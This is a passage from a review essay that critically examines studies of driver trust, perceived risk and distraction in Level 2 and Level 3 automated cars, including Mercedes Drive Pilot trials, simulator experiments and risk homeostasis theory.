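These explanations are hard to separate in the figures on misuse. *Outcomes of the educational campaign and driver training* (Beckmann, Fesalbon et al., 2025), a report from the European automated-driving project Hi-Drive, describes a study of 50 people who had used a Level 2 system for 12 months. The drivers had misused the system in 57% of the safety-critical events that involved it, for example by doing something else, taking their hands off the wheel or using it off the highway. People with a more positive attitude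 to the system were more likely to misuse it. That fits an explanation based on over-trust, but people can like a system without overestimating it, and may well like it because it makes checking a phone easier. The 57% also covers only safety-critical events, so it does not show how often drivers misused the system in general.

### Thirty first drives in a Mercedes

Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, tested how first using a production Level 3 car in real traffic affects people's trust. The Technical University of Darmstadt had bought the car, a Mercedes-Benz EQS with Drive Pilot. At the time, Drive Pilot worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, in generally good conditions, away from roadworks and with another vehicle ahead.

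The 30 participants, 21 men and 9 women, were between 21 and 69 years old and had never driven a Level 3 car. They watched a two-minute video about the system, answered questions about it and filled in the twelve-item trust scale. They then drove 25 km to get used to the car before reaching a 4 km stretch of the A60 motorway, where they could turn on Drive Pilot. Everyone completed at least one lap of a 17 km circuit that took them past this stretch twice. The researchers ran the drives during the morning and evening commute, and a supervisor filmed the participants and noted their reactions. Afterwards the participants filled in the trust scale again and were interviewed.

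Participants turned the system on about five times each, and it stayed on for 3.2 minutes on average. The shortest period was around 30 seconds and the longest 28 minutes. If the average is per activation, a typical participant had about 15 minutes of automated driving.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Before the drive | After the drive | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 | 6.12 | Yes |
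| Mistrust | 2.55 | 2.03 | Yes |
| Importance of eyes for control | 6.23 | 5.23 | Yes |
| Importance of hands for control | 5.80 | 4.70 | Yes |
| Importance of feet for control | 4.63 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Perceived safety | 4.43 | 4.70 | No (p = 0.12) |
| Anxiety | 1.87 | 1.56 | No (p = 0.07) |

The rise in trust is large. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues describe all the significant changes in trust and in the importance of eyes, hands and feet as strong effects, but the effect sizes they print seem to be the standard deviations of the individual changes. The formula in their methods gives an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations for trust, compared with the printed 1.13. For the importance of eyes, it gives a moderate effect of about 0.57, compared with the printed 1.55.

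Participants also disagreed more about the importance of their eyes after the drive than before it, with the standard deviation rising from 1.43 to 2.03. The interviews suggest this was because nine people felt unable to turn away from the driving, believing they had to monitor the system, and four found using it as strenuous as driving. Most participants expected regular use to increase their trust and let them turn away more often.

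Average perceived safety rose by 0.27 points, but with 30 people the data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 0.6. In the interviews, everyone reported feeling safe during the automated drive, although ten people needed a short time to get used to it first.

The study had no control group, so something other than Drive Pilot may have caused some of the rise in trust. Participants had spent a morning or an afternoon in a luxury electric car with a researcher who was clearly interested in their opinion of it. A comparison group could have driven the same route in the same car with only Level 2 available. The introductory video probably does not explain the rise, because participants watched it before giving their first trust ratings. The participants came from a pool of volunteers at the university and were mostly comfortable with technology. More sceptical drivers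 might have responded differently.

### Over-trust or a correct lesson

The rated importance of eyes fell from 6.23 before the drive to 5.23 after it. This fall was a partial move towards the correct view rather than a warning sign, because a Level 3 driver has to look at the road only at the handover. Before the drive, participants were still thinking like drivers of ordinary cars. The nine who believed they had to monitor the system were, if anything, relying on it less than the rules allow.

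The same goes for trust. A rating of 6.12 out of 7 is high, but Hua and colleagues found that little is known about the safety of Level 3 cars on real roads, so there is no failure rate to compare it with. If Drive Pilot is extremely reliable in slow traffic, 6.12 may be about right or even a little low.

The case for concern is that a quarter of an hour in a traffic jam provides almost no evidence about failures that might happen once in thousands of hazards. Participants would have had much the same experience in a car that failed ten times as often, and their trust would probably have risen just as much. They learned correctly that the system steers and brakes competently in ordinary traffic, but they could not have learned how it performs in the rare cases where a driver who is looking away would be in danger.

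Participants couldn't always understand why Drive Pilot switched itself off or wouldn't turn back on, and a message that the road section was "unsuitable" left them wondering why. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues found that this did not reduce trust or acceptance. Participants may have ignored a sign of the system's limited ability, but it seems at least as likely that they saw a car that wouldn't drive itself where it shouldn't as cautious.

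Schwindt-Drews and colleagues also saw what they describe as a tendency towards careless misuse. Two participants tried to change their seating position during automated driving, which could have delayed a takeover. Others let go of the steering wheel while using the car's Level 2 system after using Level 3, and the car had to warn them to hold the wheel again. The researchers could not determine whether these drivers overestimated the system or were confused about which mode was active.

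Low functional specificity could also explain why drivers had their hands off the wheel. A driver might know that Level 2 was on but trust it too much because Level 3 had just driven so well. This would be genuine over-trust in Level 2, caused by justified trust in Level 3. Habit might have the same effect, since the drivers had just spent several minutes with their hands in their laps. The researchers could have distinguished between some of these explanations by asking each driver, at the moment of the warning, which system they thought was on. An answer of "Level 2" would have ruled out mode confusion.

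Drivers can also have mistaken ideas about a system before they use it. For *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) watched people use different driving automation systems, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them in depth. Drivers made errors, including mode confusion, whichever display they had, and the researchers concluded that preconceptions were a major cause of misuse. Hua and colleagues give the example of a driver whose trust in Drive Pilot starts high because of the Mercedes name, then falls when the driver discovers that the system isn't available everywhere. Use would reduce over-trust in a driver like that.

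### Six sessions in a simulator

Seeing what happens once the novelty has worn off takes more than one drive. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) had 30 drivers use a simulated Level 3 car in six sessions. Four of the main drives lasted half an hour and two lasted two hours, for a total of about six hours per person. The study drew on the methods of L3Pilot, a European project that tested Level 3 functions from 2017 to 2021.

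The car drove at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes by itself. It issued a takeover request 15 seconds before motorway exits and junctions, roadworks, heavy rain and stretches with poor lane markings. If the driver did not respond in that time, the car stopped safely. Participants could do other things while the car was driving, and the researchers recorded how much of the time they did.

| Statement | Average agreement, session 1 | Average agreement, session 6 |
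|---|---|---|
| Trust the system | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| Felt safe driving with the system | 1.73 | 1.93 |
| Driving was stressful | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Would use the time for other activities | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| Want to monitor the system's performance | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Monitored the environment more | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Takeover requests warned appropriately | 2.47 | 2.54 |

Metz and colleagues conclude that with repeated use, drivers trust the system more, feel safer and less stressed, see less need to monitor it, and pay less attention to the road. They also found that drivers spent more of the automated driving time on other activities, especially ones that occupied both hands.

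The averages move in those directions, but the evidence that trust rose is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The published t-tests compare each session's average rating with a fixed value of 1 on the scale. They show that trust was above 1 in sessions 1 and 6, but do not test whether it changed between them. The rise of 0.28 would be statistically significant only if people's ratings in the two sessions were fairly strongly correlated, at about 0.6 or higher. That is possible, since people tend to answer the same question similarly each time. Agreement about monitoring the environment fell by more, 0.73, which would be statistically significant even if the ratings were uncorrelated, although one such result among 19 statements deserves some caution.

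Trust was already fairly high after the first session, which left less room for growth later. Together with the 1.28-point jump in the Mercedes, this suggests that much of the change may happen in the first hour. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales, and because Metz and colleagues took their first rating after a drive instead of before one.

It is also hard to see any over-trust in these results. The six drives included 20 planned takeover requests, each with 15 seconds' notice, and none of the listed situations was a silent failure. Within this simulator, a driver who expected a warning every time was right, and had some evidence for expecting it. If the car had announced only 90% of its limits, the chance of it announcing all 20 would have been about 12%. The study can't establish whether the participants would have given the same ratings to a car that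 deserved less trust.

Schwindt-Drews and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the earlier research, writing that people who drive with a system without experiencing its limits quickly come to overestimate it and behave carelessly. They cite a later simulator study by Metz and others, and interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. The Tesla system requires constant supervision, so carelessness among its users is weak evidence of over-trust at Level 3.

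The number of hours may also matter less than what happens in them. *Trust in automated driving systems*, a Technical University of Munich note on its own review of the research, reports that people's trust depends on the order and perceived quality of their experiences as well as their duration. A driver may learn something quite different from six hours with 20 well-explained takeovers than from six hours with none. Kraus and colleagues found in their simulator that failures also lower trust for a time, so whether use produces over-trust may depend on how recently something went wrong.

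### What drivers forget about the limits

Testing what people know about automated driving is a better way to look for over-trust than asking them to rate their trust, because their answers can be marked right or wrong. In *An online-survey on user expectations and mental model of automated driving*, Metz, Wörle and Neukum asked people to judge whether statements about automated driving were accurate.

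Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, used a questionnaire about Drive Pilot itself to measure how accurate and complete people's understanding of it was. The 29 participants, who had never used a Level 3 car, answered it before receiving any information about the system, after a short instructional video, and after a drive on a German motorway.

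Participants understood the system's core functions well from the start, but their understanding of its limits and operation had considerable gaps and misconceptions. Their understanding became more accurate after the video and again after the drive. It also became more complete after the video, but less complete after the drive, particularly for limits they had not encountered on the road.

The most specific evidence of how use might lead to over-trust comes from Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, who conclude that knowledge of rarely encountered limits decays quickly without reinforcement. A drive can therefore improve a driver's understanding of the car's everyday behaviour but make them more likely to overestimate it in unusual situations, because they have forgotten what it can't cope with.

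That argument is missing two steps. Forgetting a limit would have to raise people's trust, or at least stop them from lowering it when the limit became relevant, but the reported results cover only understanding. The forgotten limit would also have to be one the car doesn't warn about. If a driver forgets that Drive Pilot can't operate in roadworks, the car reminds them with a takeover request. The danger comes from limits the car may fail to detect, and forgetting the limits it does announce doesn't increase that danger.

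Research on this is still sparse. Beckmann and colleagues note that most studies of how drivers understand and use automation concern lower levels, where the driver has to supervise, and that research on higher levels is lacking.

### Comparing trust with a known failure rate

To show over-trust, researchers need to know how often the car fails and how often its drivers expect it to fail. In a simulator, the researchers set the failure rate. In the Purdue study, 20 people rated their current trust while driving a simulated Level 3 car that could complete the whole route without error, although nobody told them so. No rating could have been too high for that drive, so a test for over-trust would need a car that sometimes fails.

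Researchers could measure over-trust without most participants experiencing a miss. They could run the simulated car through 10,000 hazards beforehand and count how many it handled, announced and missed, then ask drivers to estimate those three numbers before their first drive and after each later one. A driver who expected two misses when the true figure was ten would be over-trusting the car, however they rated their trust on a seven-point scale. If drivers' estimates became more optimistic over several sessions, but those of a control group given the same information without driving did not, that would be good evidence that use produces over-trust.

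People find very small probabilities hard to judge, so some of the estimates would be little more than guesses. Researchers could check them by having drivers choose between bets, such as one that wins a prize if the car gets through the next 1,000 hazards without a miss and one that wins the same prize if they draw a white ball from an urn with known odds. Researchers could also tell drivers the true failure rate. Drivers who then read or watched films as much as before had not been relying on a mistaken belief about that rate.

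None of this would settle whether owners of production cars over-trust them, because the cars' failure rates would still be unknown. Makers would have to publish how often their cars missed a hazard without warning and how far the cars had driven. Hua and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the UN's broader framework for automated driving, then in draft, included obligations to report on safety after cars go on sale. Hazards missed without warning may still be difficult to count, since nothing prompts a car to record an object it failed to detect unless it hits the object.

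## Whether drivers of Level 3 cars perceive less risk

A driver can over-trust a car and still feel nervous in it. Over-trust would cause the harm researchers fear only if it made a drive feel less dangerous than it is. Very few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence concerns how people react to danger they can see, but a driver looking at a screen would not see a failure coming if the car gave no warning.

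### What perceived risk is

Actual risk combines the probability of an accident with its severity, and drivers' perception of it can be inaccurate. For example, driving half a second behind another car feels normal to many commuters, even though it is dangerous. Passing a lorry in a narrow lane can feel alarming even when there is plenty of room.

Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, distinguish risk perception from hazard perception, the skill of spotting danger. A driver has to notice a stopped lorry before judging how likely the car is to hit it. Someone absorbed in a film may therefore feel safe because they have looked at the road and found it quiet, or because they have not looked. The paper also cites an experiment in which people judging risk in real time gave more weight to the likelihood of a crash, while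 those judging it in hindsight gave more weight to its severity. A rating given after a drive may thus measure something slightly different from one given during it.

Trust is an attitude to the car, while perceived risk depends on everything around it, including ice and other drivers. When Stapel and colleagues asked people driving a Level 2 car on Dutch roads about their trust, it averaged 75% for the automation and 84% for the situation. Trust in the situation was presumably higher because the drivers were also relying on themselves. Comfort is broader than perceived risk, since jerky braking or a hot cabin can make a ride unpleasant without making it dangerous. Perceived safety is usually just the inverse of perceived risk, and He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) treat them as one concept in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*.

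Several studies have found that people who trust driving automation more also perceive much less risk. He et al. note that researchers disagree about why. Some think people base their trust on how risky the situation seems, some think trust lowers perceived risk, and others think each affects the other. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations.

Changes over time are more informative, and at Level 3 trust and perceived safety do not consistently change together. In the Drive Pilot study, trust rose sharply while perceived safety did not change significantly. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports the reverse from a road test of a prototype Level 3 car by Metz and others, in which perceived safety improved with repeated drives but overall trust did not increase. If trust regularly lowered perceived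 risk, trust and perceived safety should have risen together in both studies. Studies of this size can easily miss a modest change, so these results cast doubt on that effect but do not refute it.

### Theories of how people adjust to risk

The idea that people respond to safer technology by taking more risks is much older than automated driving. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, its target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people are willing to accept in return for benefits such as getting somewhere sooner. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's (ILO) Encyclopaedia, compares the process to a thermostat. When the risk drivers feel differs from the risk they accept, they become more or less careful until the two match.

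A thermometer that always reads two degrees too low leaves the house two degrees too warm. In the same way, people who consistently underestimate risk end up with more of it than they wanted. Suppose a driver is willing to accept 10 units of risk an hour, and that watching a film multiplies both felt and actual risk by 2.5:

| Situation | Risk the driver feels | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 10 | 10 |
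| Automation on, watching the road | 4 | 8 |
| Automation on, watching a film | 10 | 20 |

In this invented example, the automation makes an attentive driver a little safer, but the driver thinks it makes them much safer. They respond by watching a film, which raises the actual risk to twice that of driving by hand. The drive feels exactly as risky as before, so a researcher who compared only the ratings of felt risk in the first and last rows would conclude that the risk had not changed.

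In Wilde's account, people eventually correct such mistakes when accidents show them that the roads are more dangerous than they thought. The *Accident Models* article cites Sweden and Iceland, where serious accidents fell sharply after the switch to driving on the right, then returned to their earlier trend once people found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This correction would work poorly for silent failures, because a driver might use the car for years without encountering one.

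Critics dispute the theory, and Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out arguments on both sides in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. The strong version implies that better brakes or wider lanes can't lastingly reduce accidents unless people also become less willing to take risks. The concern about Level 3 cars requires only a weaker claim, that drivers who think they are safer take more risks, which offsets part of the safety they think they have gained.

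In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen suggest instead that drivers pursue their goals while feeling no risk of an accident. In their account, drivers feel fear only when risk exceeds a threshold, and experience shifts that threshold until they habitually leave margins that are too short. If this is right, most ratings of perceived risk should be at the bottom of the scale whether the human or the car is driving, with brief peaks when something goes wrong.

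Neither theory covers differences between people in much detail. In *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings*, Rudin-Brown and Noy (2002) tested a model that links the size of the adjustment to a person's propensity to trust automation, their appetite for thrills and their "locus of control", meaning whether they think events depend on themselves or on outside forces. In a simulator and on a test track, drivers entered numbers on a device while a system warned them when they drifted out of lane. Drivers tended to trust the systems highly, even those that were deliberately inaccurate. People who attribute events to outside forces, and people with little appetite for thrills, were more likely to report that their trust had risen, however accurate the warnings were. The result for people with little appetite for thrills suggests that over-trust is not mainly a problem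 of reckless drivers.

A Level 3 car sets the speed and the distance to the car ahead, so drivers can adjust little except their attention, that is, how often they look up and how absorbed they become in something else.

### Forty drivers in sun, rain and a swerving car

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested how drivers of a simulated Level 3 car respond when the danger increases. The 40 participants were aged 19 to 52 and had little or no experience of automated driving. Each completed three drives of about 15 minutes on the same 33 km stretch of motorway, with a tablet beside them showing YouTube videos. The researchers told them nothing about the system's limits. They said participants could do other things while the automation was on but remained responsible for safety.

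The first drive was sunny, and the automation worked reliably. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, but paid everyone the full amount. Participants rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

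| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Share of gaze on the video | 42% | 27% |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The trust figures include all 40 drivers, while the takeover and gaze tests appear to include 34 and 33, respectively.

In the third drive, the automation failed twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced the failures early in the drive and half experienced them late. Trust fell by 31% from its previous level after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the early-failure group, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it eventually recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more after the first failure, then went back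 to the video, and by the end they were watching the road about as much as at the start.

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The response was certainly in the right direction, since drivers trusted a swerving car in heavy rain less than a steady one in sunshine. Where they looked and what they did with their hands also matched their ratings, which studies in this field do not always find.

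The study has no measure of how dangerous either drive was, so we cannot tell whether the size of the drivers' response was right. They still spent 27% of their time on YouTube while the car wandered in its lane in the rain. That could be too much, or it could be reasonable if the car would have corrected itself every time.

The recovery of trust after the failures looks less appropriate. The car had twice left its lane, drivers had no explanation, and nothing suggested that anyone had fixed the fault. A few minutes of normal driving is weak evidence that the car won't leave its lane again. The automation worked properly for the rest of the drive, so the drivers' renewed trust matched its performance, but they could not have known that it would.

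The instruction about responsibility also makes these drivers different from ordinary users of a Level 3 car, who don't have to guard against everything the car might do. People who believe they are responsible for the car's safety have more reason to look up when it rains. This belief may be why the drivers kept their eyes on the driving 58% of the time even in the sunny drive, and why they took over from the car more than once on average although it was driving well.

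Every participant did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order worked against their hypotheses, since trust tends to grow with use and should have been higher in the second drive. But their argument doesn't account for the contrast between the drives, and a swerve probably seems worse to someone who has just spent 15 minutes in a car that never swerved. The researchers had also told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, so participants may have concluded that the second version was bad. The gap in trust might have been smaller if half the participants had started with the drive in the rain.

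The high-risk drive also combined bad weather, faulty steering and money, so it is unclear which of these the drivers were reacting to. Rain makes the situation more dangerous but isn't necessarily evidence of poor automation, as swerving is. A production Level 3 car should also hand control back in weather outside its operating conditions, so its driver might never face the choice these participants did.

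Ebinger and colleagues did not ask how risky the drives felt, which is the study's most important limitation for assessing over-trust. They varied the danger and measured trust, use and gaze. Their results support the view that danger lowers trust and makes people watch more closely, but do not show whether high trust makes people feel less danger, which the worry about over-trust assumes.

### Danger that gives no cue

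In Ebinger and colleagues' study, everything that should have put drivers on their guard was easy to notice. They spent the largest share of their time on the video in the calm, sunny drive, where nothing prompted them to look up. A silent failure can happen in the same conditions, so drivers who watch more closely when they see rain or feel a swerve may have no reason to do so when the system fails.

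On-road evidence suggests that even attentive drivers often don't feel a hidden danger. Stapel and colleagues gave drivers of a Level 2 car a pressure sensor to squeeze whenever they felt at risk. Driving less than 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle leaves almost no time to react if it brakes, yet drivers squeezed the sensor in only 3.2% of such episodes. On quiet motorways, switching on the automation cut these episodes from about 81 to 11 an hour. Perceived risk did not change significantly, so the drivers seem not to have noticed that the hazard had largely gone.

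Stapel and colleagues say that, in contrast to close following, drivers often did find it risky when a collision was less than three seconds away at the current speeds. Their figures show a smaller contrast, since drivers squeezed to signal risk in just 5.3% of those moments. Half of the 30 participants admitted they sometimes forgot to squeeze, so the true shares are probably higher. Still, the pattern is close to what Summala and Näätänen's theory predicts, with experienced drivers feeling no risk most of the time, even when their margins are thin.

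In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) randomly assigned 67 people to two groups in a Level 3 simulator study that included a silent failure. The high-risk group watched videos of automated cars malfunctioning and then drove in fog. The low-risk group watched videos of automated cars anticipating hazards and then drove in sunshine. Everyone played Tetris on a tablet during two 15-minute drives. In one drive, the car issued four correct takeover requests. In the other, it issued two correct requests and one false alarm, and missed one hazard.

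Participants rated their awareness of the situation every 30 seconds, and their trust and perceived risk after each drive. Perceived risk did not differ significantly between the two conditions, despite the fog and the alarming videos. The automation errors significantly affected trust and rated awareness, and awareness was higher in the drive with errors. Drivers also looked more often at the centre of the road and less often at the game in that drive.

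This weakens the study as evidence about perceived risk. The researchers tried to vary how much risk people perceived, but the ratings don't show that they succeeded. Any difference between the groups could come from the fog itself, which gives people a practical reason to watch the road more closely. A single rating after 15 minutes may also be too coarse to reflect a missed hazard that lasted a few seconds. The researchers had also warned everyone beforehand that the car might miss an obstacle, so even the low-risk group had a reason for caution that a buyer of a production car might lack.

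Drivers' ratings of their own awareness may also be unreliable. Avetisyan and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict these ratings and found that predicted awareness rose with the number of looks at the Tetris game and fell with the number of looks at the road. They call this counterintuitive. One possible reason is that drivers who feel aware of the situation let themselves look at the game more often. If so, a driver's sense of being aware would be a poor guide to whether they had seen what the car missed.

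### Calculating perceived risk from traffic

A single rating cannot show when in a drive a person felt at risk. Researchers have therefore built models that calculate perceived risk from the movements of nearby vehicles. Many start from the time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. One divided by the time to collision gives a measure of how fast the vehicle ahead appears to grow in the driver's view, a strong natural signal of danger.

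In a study by He and colleagues, 25 people supervised a simulated Level 2 car while other vehicles merged in front of it or braked hard. After each event, participants said how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation. The motion of the surrounding vehicles relative to the car explained most of the variation in both answers. Personal characteristics had modest effects. Experienced drivers were less sensitive to risk, and women perceived more of it than men. Participants also trusted the automation more the second time they met the same kind of event.

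*A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) offers a more general method, based on how hard a collision would be to avoid. The model treats the car's speed and direction as a point on a plane and works out which speeds and directions would be safe, allowing for uncertainty about what other vehicles will do. Perceived risk depends on the distance from the car's current point to the safe region. If a car doing 30 metres per second would be safe at 24, the gap is 6 metres per second. If moving sideways at 2 metres per second would also avoid the collision, the gap is much smaller and the model gives a lower risk. The model also accounts for how severe the collision would be.

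He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people online. Participants watched short clips of motorway events from the viewpoint of someone in an automated car and rated the most dangerous moment in each. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a continuous curve of perceived risk over time. They assumed that each manoeuvre, such as a lane change or the start of braking, produces a wave of perceived risk that rises quickly and fades more slowly, and they found the combination of waves that best fitted the ratings. They determined the shape of the waves using data from people who had rated risk continuously in a simulator.

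In nine held-out simulator events, the reconstructed curves differed from the continuous ratings by about 0.29 points on a 0-to-10 scale. This was a fairly easy test, because the method started with the highest rating from each six-second segment, as well as the first and last values, and only had to fill in the rest. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the curves from traffic. Its predictions depended more on signs of conflict with other vehicles when perceived risk was rising, and more on signs of stability when it was falling.

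Engineers can use models of this kind to predict when a manoeuvre will frighten people who are watching it. The models don't account for distracted drivers at Level 3, because they were built from the ratings of people who were watching the traffic. When a car approaches an obstacle it has failed to detect, the calculated risk rises steeply, but a driver reading a novel feels none of it. Researchers could estimate how much danger drivers miss through inattention by comparing the calculated risk with the risk drivers report while they are busy with something else.

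### Sixty Australians with assisted cars

Interviews can show how people who feel safe behave over months or years. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 drivers in Australia, aged 19 to 78, by telephone. Their cars had features such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and collision warnings. These are all Level 2 or below, so the drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout.

Several participants said they felt more secure over time and did things they would have avoided in a car without assistance. One normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set the adaptive cruise control at the limit, and considered this "still safe". Another parked much closer to objects because of the reversing camera. Some briefly took their hands off the wheel while the car steered and controlled its speed.

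The cruise control example fits Wilde's theory well, because the driver used the added feeling of safety to drive faster and ended up feeling no less safe. Other examples fit less well. The same participant's husband drove at 120 km/h on roads with a limit of 100, supposedly because the car would warn him or brake, but she also said that he doesn't believe in speed limits. He might drive just as fast in an older car. Another driver switched on adaptive cruise control when tired, expecting it to react faster, while admitting that driving in that state was stupid. This driver still perceived the risk, but the technology made it seem acceptable.

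That difference matters in practice because better information about a system's failures might help someone who underestimates the danger, but would do less for someone who already knows about it and drives anyway. The interviews don't show how common either kind of driver is, since Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios do not report how many participants described each behaviour, and participants may misremember how they drove before. Much of the evidence also concerns speed, following distance and parking, which a Level 3 driver does not control while the system is on.

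### Level 3 compared with driving by hand

The most direct comparison is *A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation* (Tomasevic, Young and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study at Monash University in Australia. Forty people drove manually and in a simulated Level 3 car, at 50 and 90 km/h, in varying order. Each seven-minute drive included open road, a give-way junction, rain and fog, an oncoming car signalling to overtake, and a stretch 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle. The simulation froze for ten seconds during each event while participants rated the situation's safety from 1 to 100.

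People felt safer with the automation driving. Tomasevic and colleagues report a difference of 2.9 points, which was statistically significant but, they say, not large. This figure seems to understate their result, because in their statistical model it applies only to the open road, and the model adds a further amount for each of the other events. With those amounts included, automation raised perceived safety by about 14 points when following another car, 9 at the junction and 5 in each of the other two events, an average of about 7 points over all five. Conditions still affected the ratings far more than automation did. Rain and fog lowered them by about 40 points compared with the open road.

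This is some evidence that Level 3 automation lowers perceived risk, but participants had good reason to feel safer. The researchers had told them that the system could handle every situation in the experiment, and had programmed it to drive conservatively. They also told participants to watch the road and traffic, and gave them nothing else to do. The study therefore measures how safe an attentive person feels in a car they know to be capable, and provides little evidence about how safe someone feels while watching a film in a car that occasionally misses things.

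Other studies leave the question open. Stapel and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived risk between manual and automated driving on real roads, but their car was Level 2. Perello-March and colleagues used a simulated car that would never ask the person to take over, which is closer to Level 4. Oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain rose as the traffic became more complex, and the 20 people in the analysis reported moderate risk. The researchers had expected oxygen to stay near its resting level in ordinary traffic because people who weren't driving would perceive little risk. People evidently still perceive danger when the car is driving, at least when they have nothing else to look at, but the study had no manual drive for comparison. *Examining Drivers’ Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) measured perceived danger in 33 people, but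 in connection with transfers of control between car and driver.

### What a decisive comparison would need

A better experiment would have to establish whether Level 3 automation lowers perceived risk and whether any drop is larger than the car's performance justifies, since it is reasonable to feel safer in a safer car.

Researchers could record each participant driving manually in a simulator, then play the same drive back to them some days later as if the automation were driving. The traffic and driving style would be identical, so any difference in perceived risk would have to come from who seemed to be in control. Participants would watch the road during one playback and a film during another, in random order. The researchers would assign these activities because Wilde's theory suggests that people who can choose what to do may look away until the drive feels as risky as it did before,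 in which case their ratings would not show the initial drop in perceived risk.

At unpredictable moments, the simulator would go blank and participants would estimate how likely a crash was in the next minute and how serious it would be. Hiding the road would prevent anyone watching a film from looking up and reassessing the risk before answering. If perceived risk fell even when participants were watching the road, the automation itself would be reassuring them, but if it fell only during the film, the more likely cause would be that they had stopped seeing the traffic.

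To find out whether people feel safer than they should, the researchers would also need drives in which the car missed a known share of hazards without warning the driver. They could then compare the participants' estimates with the number of crashes in thousands of computer simulations in which the driver looked up as often as the participants did.

The study would also have to be larger than most in this field. If automation changed perceived risk by an average of 0.3 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, researchers would need about 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would then have to repeat at least the eyes-on-road part in a hidden-driver study on real roads.

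## Distraction: whether drivers who trust more look away more

Reading messages at the wheel is distraction in an ordinary car but may be correct use of a Level 3 car, so a count of glances away from the road mixes harmless and dangerous behaviour. For over-trust to cause distraction, people who trust the car more would have to look away more, and some of them would have to become too absorbed to respond. Most of the evidence is only about whether they look away more.

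### What distraction means when drivers may look away

German traffic law allows drivers to turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the car requests it. *Misuse or abuse of automation?* quotes the passage, which Wörle and Metz used as an instruction in a simulator study. The passage sets no maximum time for looking away.

This rule separates four states that would all count as inattention in an ordinary car. In permitted disengagement, the driver is doing something else but can still respond. For example, someone skimming the news hears the takeover request, puts the phone down and looks up. Another state, absorption, is what distraction means at Level 3. The driver is so caught up in an activity that they notice the request late, keep typing to the end of the sentence, or fail to notice that the car is swerving. The activity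 alone doesn't determine whether a driver is absorbed, since people can skim a thriller or become engrossed in a spreadsheet.

Mind-wandering is harder to detect because the driver's eyes are on the road. At Level 3, the rules allow mind-wandering as long as the driver would still notice a takeover request or an evident failure, but they never allow sleep.

Measures to stop drivers from becoming absorbed in other tasks could make them more likely to fall asleep. Wörle and Metz cite simulator and real-vehicle studies in which people became drowsy faster with automation than when driving by hand, and other studies in which a non-driving task held off drowsiness. In an early test-track study they describe, 8 of 30 drivers fell asleep while using a Level 3 system. A film might make a driver slower to look up but also keep them awake, so banning films could lead some drivers to fall asleep.

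### Splitting drivers by trust

*Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers who trusted automation more with those who trusted it less. The 48 participants, drivers aged 20 to 35 in Dalian, China, spent 30 minutes in a simulator that drove itself along a monotonous motorway. A tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played either variety shows or news, assigned at random. Participants filled in a 21-item trust questionnaire. The 24 who scored below the average of 3.33 out of 5 formed the low-trust group, and the other 24 the high-trust group.

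The study is closer to Level 2 than to Level 3. Zhang and colleagues don't state a level in their methods, but they introduce the study with the problem of drivers who supervise Level 2 cars badly. The simulated car steered and controlled its speed, but drivers had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared at the side of the screen, every 20 to 100 seconds. The car gave no warning, so anyone who watched only the video was neglecting part of the driving task.

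| Measure | High-trust group compared with low-trust group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the video | Longer | 0.022 |
| Time looking at the road ahead | No significant difference | 0.117 |
| Pedestrians braked for within 2.1 seconds | Fewer | 0.004 |
| Time taken to brake | Longer | 0.016 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that trusting drivers paid less attention to what was happening ahead, but their test of gaze on the road doesn't establish that. In the first ten minutes, the high-trust group looked at the road ahead for about 253 seconds and the low-trust group for about 348, assuming the published figures are in seconds. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

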